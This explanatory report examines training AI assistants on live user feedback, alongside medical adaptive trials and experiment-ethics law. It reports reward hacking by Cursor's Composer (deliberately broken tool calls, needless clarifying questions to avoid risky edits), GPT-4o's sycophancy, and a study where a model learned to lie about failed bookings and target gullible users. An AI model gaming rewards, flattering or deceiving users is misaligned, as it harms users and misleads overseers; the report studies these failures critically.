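The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came from interrupting people less. For example, if users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 700 to 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

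Tab nearly meets the conditions under which classical bandit theory works well. A bad suggestion usually distracts the programmer only for a moment, and the programmer sees the code before accepting it. The exception is a suggestion that looks right but contains a security flaw, because it earns the full reward if the programmer accepts it.

### Composer and the gaps in its reward

Cursor's second system, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands, so its mistakes can do more damage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor was training it on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. The full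 cycle takes about five hours.

The tests before release are a safeguard that the basic bandit rules lack, but they can catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Jackson and colleagues also don't describe a separate budget for harm to users.

They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
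| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error, so it's hard to judge how reliable the first two are. Faster responses may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

During training, Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A discarded example affects training like a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

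The other exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. A question can be the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. This is the problem of valuing abstention at 0 when it takes up the user's time. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They say the rate of editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

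Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits harder to sustain, because an exploit that passes a simulated test is less likely to satisfy real users with work to do. They compare each exploit to a bug report. As they acknowledge, their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. Users presumably disliked the needless questions, but the reward did not reflect this, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring a different metric. An exploit that does not affect any metric Cursor monitors could last much longer.

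Cursor has since changed the underlying model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on text followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 has succeeded Composer 2, and both build on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind, the assistant learned much more slowly. The company trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, tested it on a small number of users and released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

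The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A made-up example shows how even a small weight can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the score based on users' ratings is 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. The candid reply has the higher combined score when users' ratings have less than 20% of the weight, but above 20% the flattering reply scores higher and training favours it.

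OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The checks OpenAI required before a release did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

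The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good.

In bandit terms, the A/B test compared two arms and correctly identified the one with the higher measured reward. The problem was what OpenAI measured, so more users or a better rule for allocating them would only have made it more confident in the same choice.

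### Return rates and harmed users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising the user. OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic.

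Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who talked to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

If OpenAI assigned users to HH at random, as is standard in an A/B test, HH probably caused the higher return rate. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused the crises, because there is no comparison group. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users later that year, and in a group that large many people would have had a crisis whatever software they used. Someone who is becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot more often. HH can't explain all the cases either, because it was the standard version for only about three days, and Raine's conversations about suicide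 began in March, weeks before its release.

The conversations are still evidence of bad replies. Discouraging a suicidal teenager from talking to his family is a serious failure whether or not it changed what happened later. But we can't tell from the reported cases how many crises ChatGPT caused, or how many fewer there would have been with a less agreeable version.

The same difficulty affects a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but loneliness could lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

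OpenAI's A/B test could have provided better evidence, because random assignment makes two groups comparable. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it didn't measure whether the groups differed in either.

In August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It continued to track whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. That is often true, but the version it had just withdrawn had also raised the return rate. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

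### Models trained on simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what training on users' ratings can do when some of those users are easy to influence. Language models played all the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

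In each round, the current model answered many simulated users. The researchers then trained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process with the new version. As with Cursor Tab, the model explored only through random variation in its replies.

The experiments covered four situations:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
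| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| A user asks about politics | Agree with the user's opinion, however extreme |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. They then reduced the gameable share to 2% among users seeking support with a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize the gameable users from the descriptions of them and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

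Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that encouragement raises their ratings by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, but encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.01. Because the harmful behavior itself raises the average, a conservative bandit that compares total reward with a baseline would allow it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed up to 75% ordinary safety data into the training and had little effect on the harmful encouragement. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

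Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that still behaved harmfully, so an operator who relied on those tests could have been more confident in releasing a worse model.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that one of the four situations is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The descriptions of gameable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without that hint. Google's larger Gemma-2 models became more harmful after the same training, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted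 harm when the feedback allows it, but not how often real feedback does.

### What Meta found with real reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later used real ratings from users of Meta's assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to the assistant's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in A/B tests.

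They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions per million prompts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | −4% |
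| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The models learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" are twice as likely to receive one. The trained models began to end conversations early. One greeted a user and immediately wished them a wonderful day. At the highest weight, the models received about 280 more Love reactions per million prompts and produced about 20,800 more replies containing "bye".

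Safety scores also fell in both trained versions. Han and colleagues explain that users rarely react warmly to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model penalized valid refusals. The version trained with a moderate weight on users' reactions lost less helpfulness and produced no repetitive goodbyes, which suggests that an operator can limit the damage by giving those reactions less influence.

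The rate of Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an agreeable reply may do particular harm to someone vulnerable. But Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so the results don't show whether the trained models treated susceptible people differently, as the models in the simulations did.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that a second team at Meta developed to increase engagement with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Seven of the eight improved engagement. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used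 them.

The second figure averages use over everyone who used the characters at all, so a few very heavy users could raise it noticeably. If 99% of people keep spending an hour a week with a character and the other 1% go from one hour to ten, the average rises by 9%. Nie and colleagues don't suggest that their gains arose this way, but we can't rule it out from the average alone.

The version that failed, V12, showed the danger of relying too heavily on a reward model. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but use among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65% in this kind of comparison as a warning sign. They also found most direct signals from users too noisy to train on, and relied mainly on the judgments of trained annotators. Safety checks and adversarial testing could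 block a release, but the A/B tests measured success by engagement.

Systems other than chat assistants also learn from live users. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, an online marketplace, and learns every day from what people click. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates consistently raised the click rate. A bad search suggestion is easy to ignore, so this system, like Cursor Tab, can experiment with little harm to users.

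### Harms that immediate feedback misses

Ratings, clicks and return visits can reveal replies that users immediately dislike. They are much less useful for detecting harm that users welcome, or harm that is rare or slow to appear.

Flattery is the clearest case of a harm that users welcome. Users in OpenAI's test preferred HH, and some remained attached to the agreeable GPT-4o long afterwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that users revolted when OpenAI moved to retire the model in February 2026, partly because its replacement seemed cold. Some may simply have found GPT-4o pleasant or comforting, and adults can reasonably choose a friendlier assistant, so their attachment doesn't prove that the model harmed them. But a person who benefits and a person who is being drawn into a delusion may both give a thumbs-up,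 which makes it hard for the operator to tell them apart.

Users rejected HH after its release, and their public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. This supports the view of Jackson and colleagues that real users expose faults. But the complaints came from vocal users, while HH had done well on the ratings and return rates that OpenAI was using to compare versions. GG, which was less extreme, stayed in use for months.

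An average can hide rare harms even when an operator measures them directly. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, but it can be used to work out how large a test would have to be. If a new version doubled the rate to 0.14%, an operator would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. If a harm doubled from one user in 100,000 to two, the operator would need about 2.4 million users in each group. The operator would also need a reliable way to identify the harm, and thumbs-up ratings don't provide one.

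Composer can learn from users' reactions to an edit before the edit's faults appear. It usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an accepted edit causes a failure a week later, Cursor could have released more than 30 new versions by then. Measuring whether edits stay in the code helps a little, but faulty code can stay in place for months before anyone discovers the fault.

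Effects on people can be slow too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. By the end of the 14 days, loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks later, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Feelings of competence and autonomy did not differ significantly between the groups at the end of the 14 days, but both were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the 14-day group at the later survey. A seven-day A/B test would have ended before the differences in competence and autonomy appeared.

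The effects are small and self-reported. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the end, and only 442 people answered the later survey. Of those who completed the 14 days, 81% fully complied. Zhao and colleagues removed AI assistants altogether, so their trial doesn't show how any particular reply style affects users. It is relevant here because some effects of using an assistant may take weeks to become measurable.

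An operator could look for such effects by keeping some randomly chosen users on an older version for several weeks and comparing their wellbeing with everyone else's. Medical researchers test treatments similarly, but normally only on people who have agreed to take part.

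## What do medicine and the law require of experiments on people?

Medical researchers comparing two treatments normally need their patients' consent, an ethics committee's approval and a plan for stopping early, while a company comparing two reply styles on its users usually needs none of these. The original example of a bandit problem also came from medicine, but doctors have made very little use of the solution. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, reported that no clinical trial had yet applied the theory.

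### A trial run by the Gittins index

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 148 patients, in which the standard treatment works for 30% of people and the new one for 50%. They ran it 10,000 times with each of several allocation rules. A trial's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of the assumed size exists.

| Allocation rule | Patients treated successfully | Power |
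|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Thompson sampling (a cautious version) | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | 66.0 | 79.9% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 36.4% |

If every patient had received the better treatment, the average would have been 74. The Gittins index comes close to that, but nearly two thirds of the trials that use it fail to show that the new treatment works.

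The index almost always identifies the better treatment, and it stopped using the new treatment by mistake in only 0.35% of trials. Power is low because the index assigns, on average, only 19 patients to the standard treatment and 129 to the new one. With groups this unequal, the estimated difference between treatments is about 45% more uncertain than with two groups of 74.

The index also biases the results. It stops assigning patients to a treatment after a run of bad luck, so the treatment's measured success rate has no chance to rise back toward its true value. The standard treatment's measured success rate averaged 23% instead of 30%, which made the new treatment look 27 percentage points better when the real difference was 20.

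Later patients can therefore lose more than the 11 successes that present patients gain. Suppose doctors adopt the new treatment only if the trial gives a significant result. Equal randomization raises the chance of that by 44.5 percentage points, and each later patient who gets the new treatment has a 20-point higher chance of success. The expected gain is 0.089 successes per later patient, so equal randomization does more good if the result determines the treatment of more than about 124 later patients.

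The operator of an assistant, by contrast, can keep using the better reply style without persuading anyone else. It needs a reliable comparison mainly when someone outside the company has to check a claim, such as that a new version is no more harmful than the old one.

Villar and colleagues propose the controlled Gittins approach as a remedy for trials with several new treatments. In a trial with four arms, one patient in every four gets the standard treatment, and the index allocates the others among the new treatments. In a simulated trial with 423 patients, this approach gave 182 successes and 92.5% power. Equal randomization gave 148 successes and 81.4% power, and the ordinary index gave 198 successes and 42.8% power. The controlled approach did better than equal randomization on both measures because it kept a large control group and concentrated patients on the best new treatment.

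The index is still hard to use in practice because it requires one patient's result before it assigns the next patient, and many treatments take months to show an effect. It also assigns treatments at random only to break ties, so a doctor who can predict the next assignment could choose which patient to enrol. Later researchers have tried to add randomness to the index. *A Novel Statistical Test for Treatment Differences in Clinical Trials* (2020) develops a test for trials that use one such version, the forward-looking Gittins index.

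### The trial with one control patient

In 1985, doctors in Michigan published a trial whose adaptive rule produced an extreme version of this imbalance. They tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with severe respiratory failure. For many years, at least 80% of infants severely ill with one such condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension, had died under conventional treatment. Several hospitals were reporting that at least 80% survived with ECMO.

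*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) used a rule called randomized play-the-winner. The rule assigns each infant a treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers then add a ball for that treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies.

The first infant received ECMO and survived, which raised the next infant's chance of ECMO from 1/2 to 2/3. The second infant received conventional treatment and died, which raised the chance to 3/4. The other ten infants all received ECMO and survived.

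Taken alone, these results provide a lot of evidence about survival with ECMO and almost none about survival with conventional treatment. Eleven survivors out of 11 imply, with 95% confidence, a survival rate of at least 76%, but one death out of one is consistent with any survival rate up to 95%. The case for ECMO therefore depended on the earlier death rates. If each infant had an 80% chance of dying without ECMO, the chance that all 11 would have survived without it was about one in 49 million.

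Some statisticians thought this settled the question and that giving any more infants conventional treatment would be unethical. Others objected that the earlier infants might have been sicker, or that ordinary care might have improved since. *The Story of ECMO* calls the 1985 study the critical trial and presents its design as a way to reduce the ethical dilemma of a trial in which the measured outcome is death. But the design drew criticism and further trials followed, according to Neonatology on the Web.

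Doctors at Harvard published the next trial in 1989. They assigned infants to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until four had died in one group, and then gave all later infants the other treatment. In the first stage, all nine infants on ECMO survived, and four of the ten on conventional treatment died. Of the next 20 infants, all on ECMO, 19 survived. The 60% survival rate under conventional treatment was about three times what the older figures implied, so the sceptics had been right to distrust those figures.

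A larger British trial, published in 1996, randomly assigned 185 infants to ECMO or conventional treatment. In the conventional group 54 of 92 died, compared with 30 of 93 in the ECMO group. The infants had a wider range of illnesses than those at Harvard, so the two trials' death rates aren't directly comparable, but the British trial confirmed that ECMO saves lives. Getting this further evidence meant giving 92 infants the less effective treatment. About 24 more of them would have lived if their death rate had matched the ECMO group's.

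### How trials protect their participants

Informed consent is the most familiar protection. Researchers must tell people what the trial involves, what the risks are and that they can leave at any time. Consent was disputed in the Harvard trial because the doctors asked parents for it only if their child had been assigned to ECMO. They reasoned that the other infants were getting the treatment they would have had anyway. But the parents of those infants didn't know that their child was in a trial, or that the treatment had been chosen at random.

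A second requirement is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, which ethicists call equipoise. Teaching slides from a bioethics course at the NIH, the main US agency for medical research, cover both sides of the argument about ECMO. A doctor who is convinced that it works can't ethically let chance decide who gets it, but only a controlled trial will convince other doctors, and many more babies will live if those doctors then adopt ECMO. One common answer is that experts as a group have to be uncertain, even if an individual doctor has a strong opinion.

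Bandit rules fit this requirement badly. A consistent learner keeps using an arm long after the evidence suggests it is worse, as in the 677 uses of the worse style in the Lai–Robbins example. A medical trial would normally stop at that point.

Stopping rules determine when that happens. Researchers can't simply stop at the first significant result, for the reason Robbins gave. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If researchers test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. One standard solution is to require a stricter level at each check, about 1.6% for five checks. Rules for stopping because of harm are often less strict, since researchers need less proof to withdraw a new treatment than to recommend it.

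An independent monitoring board usually makes the checks. Its members have no stake in the treatment, and they see the results for each group while the doctors and the sponsor do not. They can recommend stopping the trial if a treatment is clearly better or is doing harm, or if the trial is unlikely to reach a conclusion. The board of the British ECMO trial recommended ending recruitment early once the difference in deaths was clear. In a company's A/B test, by contrast, the people who see the results often work for the team that wants to release the new version.

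Regulators allow adaptive trials but require researchers to plan the changes in advance. The main international guidance is ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft from a council that includes drug regulators and companies. It covers confirmatory trials whose design may change in pre-specified ways after an interim analysis, according to the European regulator's summary, EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*. A review in the trade publication pharmaphorum, *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, lists the draft's main principles as control of false positives, appropriate estimates of the treatment's effect and protection of the trial's integrity. The first two are hard to meet with the Gittins index. Villar and colleagues had to adjust the standard test to control false positives, and their estimates were still biased.

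The US Food and Drug Administration also advises researchers to hide adaptive changes from doctors and participants as far as possible, as GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* reports. This is hard when the allocation itself changes, because a doctor who sees ten infants in a row receive ECMO can guess which treatment is doing better.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one.

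### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words for one group, and some that contained negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted from a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

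Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones.

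The article treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Nobody had told them about the experiment or let them opt out, and journalists found that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern, noting that Facebook may not have followed the principles of informed consent. Critics pointed out that Facebook had not excluded people with depression.

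Kramer defended the study by saying that Facebook wanted to test a common belief that seeing friends' happy posts made users feel worse. Other defenders argued that Facebook already filtered every user's feed by rules whose emotional effects nobody had measured, so the experiment exposed people to little that was new. The average effect was also extremely small, at one word per thousand, but that doesn't rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, and the study did not measure how anyone felt. Kramer himself wrote that the benefits may not have justified the anxiety the paper caused.

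### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They wanted to find out how persuasive language models are in a real debate. Members didn't know they were arguing with software, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

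Some of the comments were written under false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

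A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers argued that society needed to know about this danger and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. They also said that a person had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university at first called the insights important and the risks minimal.

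The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it ended, replied that people had come there to talk to other people. An ethics committee at the university had warned beforehand that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

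The claim that only deception could answer the question is also weak, because other researchers have measured how persuasive language models are with volunteers who knew they were in a study. Volunteers may behave differently from people in a real argument. That is a reason to interpret the results with care, but it doesn't justify deceiving people with an invented rape survivor.

### What US law covers

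The main US rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, require review by an ethics board and usually informed consent. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would not be practicable otherwise. But the rules apply to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and to institutions that have agreed to follow them. They also define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. For both reasons, the rules normally don't cover a privately funded company that tests two reply styles to improve its own product.

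Academics took part in Facebook's study, but Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the academics had access only to the results.

Other US laws cover part of the gap. Tests of drugs and medical devices need consent and review regardless of who funds them, and this could apply to an assistant that qualifies as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Maryland extends the Common Rule's protections to all human-subjects research in the state, and two law professors argued that Facebook had broken that law. These laws do not create a general duty to tell users that they are in an A/B test.

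### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for testing AI on people outside a laboratory, which it calls testing in real-world conditions. The Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not real-world testing. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which borrows heavily from medical trials.

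Under Article 60, a company must submit a testing plan to the national authority and get it approved. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law says otherwise. The test can last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The company is also liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

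Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent before the test starts. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, and the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. It must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

Article 60 also requires that the company be able to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An employer can ignore a program's ranking of job applicants, but an assistant's advice would be much harder to reverse once the user has acted on it.

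However, the two articles cover only high-risk systems that are not yet on the market. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general assistant that answers questions or writes code is not usually classed as high-risk, so a test like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update would probably not have needed consent under Article 61. Data-protection law still applies to any personal data in such a test, and the Act also bans some forms of harmful manipulation.

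The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61, which are in a different chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* also gives 2 August 2026 for the amendment that extended real-world testing to regulated products.

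This gives companies an incentive to skip testing under Article 60. Until December 2027, a company could release a new recruitment system to every employer without meeting the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, but a company that first tested the same system under Article 60 would need an approved plan and the consent of everyone in the test. It isn't clear how strictly authorities will apply the testing rules in the meantime, because the EU also postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system.

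### Is an untested release also an experiment?

A similar oddity exists outside the law. Critics may accuse a company of experimenting on people if it gives a new reply style to half its users and compares the results, but they usually call it an update if the company gives the style to everyone without a comparison. Yet the update exposes more people to the same unknown effect, and the company learns less from it.

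Suppose a new style seriously harms one user in 1,000, and the company would notice within a week whether it tested the style or released it fully. A release to a million people would seriously harm about 1,000 of them, while a test on 10,000 would harm about ten.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who defended Facebook's study, has argued that people wrongly treat an existing practice as safe just because nobody is testing it. She and her colleagues examined this attitude in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Participants generally accepted either printing the precautions on doctors' badges or hanging them on the wall as a poster, but many objected to a randomized comparison of the two.

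Later work suggests that people's objections can be more reasonable than this. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues found in *Critical Condition* (2020) that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked the worst version it tested. If so, people who objected to Facebook's study may have objected mainly to making friends' posts gloomier, and may have objected just as much if Facebook had done it to everyone.

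The argument that every release is an experiment is persuasive only when the company could responsibly give either version to all its users. The Zurich experiment fails this condition, because no forum could responsibly fill its discussions with invented victims. The argument also leaves out a third option, asking for volunteers first. Volunteers may differ from other users, but they can still reveal the more obvious faults before anyone else encounters them.

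Knowingly giving some people a version the company believes is worse is also morally different from giving everyone the version it believes is best. A bandit learner raises this problem every time it explores an arm that looks worse, while an equal split between two versions that look equally good doesn't raise it at the start. The benefit to later users may justify such exploration when the worst result is a wasted minute, but it is a poor justification for exposing someone to serious harm without asking them.

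As the GPT-4o update showed, a test protects users only if the company measures the harm and is willing to act on it.

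## How could an exploration budget for an assistant be set?

Before a trial begins, an operator has to decide how much harm to allow. An exploration budget expresses that decision as numerical limits on the total harm the trial may cause and on the risk to any one user. Software companies have published methods for releasing new features gradually and withdrawing them if something goes wrong. The procedure below adapts those methods to an assistant, and the right-hand column lists the parts that are proposals.

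| Step | Established practice | Proposal for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude high-stakes contexts | Test replies on topics such as suicide and health before a release | Keep untested replies out of such conversations altogether |
| Test offline | Run standard tests, ask experts to try the system, estimate results from old records | Require a fixed number of harmless tests before any ordinary user takes part |
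| Set limits | Limit the total loss on a business measure | Set a separate harm budget and a cap for each user |
| Expose users in stages | Release to 1% of users, then 5%, and so on | Set the size of each stage by the highest plausible harm rate |
| Monitor, stop and roll back | Test the results continuously and restore the old version if they get worse | Give a measure of severe harm the power to stop the release by itself |
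| Keep a comparison group | Sometimes hold back a few users for a month or more | Do this by default, and measure wellbeing as well as use |

### Where not to experiment

The operator starts by listing the kinds of conversation that never receive an untested reply, such as those about suicide, medicines or deleting files. Users in these conversations still get the established reply, so excluding them avoids the harm that refusing to answer can do. But the filter that recognizes these conversations will miss some. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes and the filter catches 95% of those, a trial that draws on a million conversations will still include about 500 high-stakes ones.

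The list can also go out of date. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. And live trials can't improve replies on listed topics, so the operator has to rely on specialists instead.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

An operator can sometimes estimate how well a new policy would do without showing it to anyone. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the Safe Exploration Algorithm described earlier depends on it. Suppose there are records of n conversations. In conversation i, the old policy π₀ gave reply yᵢ in context xᵢ and received reward rᵢ. The estimated average reward of a new policy π is

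(1/n) · Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

The fraction is an importance weight. It is above 1 for replies the new policy would give more often than the old one did, and below 1 for replies it would give less often.

For example, suppose the old policy used style A in 9,000 conversations, with 5,400 successes, and style B in 1,000, with 700 successes. The new policy would use each style half the time. Each success with A has a weight of 0.5/0.9 and each success with B has a weight of 0.5/0.1, so the weighted successes are 3,000 for A and 3,500 for B. Dividing their sum by the 10,000 conversations gives an estimated success rate of 65%.

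Now suppose the new policy would use A half the time and an untried style, C, the other half. The records contain no examples of C, so only A contributes and the estimate is 30%. If C would succeed 80% of the time, the true figure is 70%. Collecting more records from the old policy wouldn't help. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that the estimate is too low, on average, by exactly the expected reward from replies that the old policy never gave.

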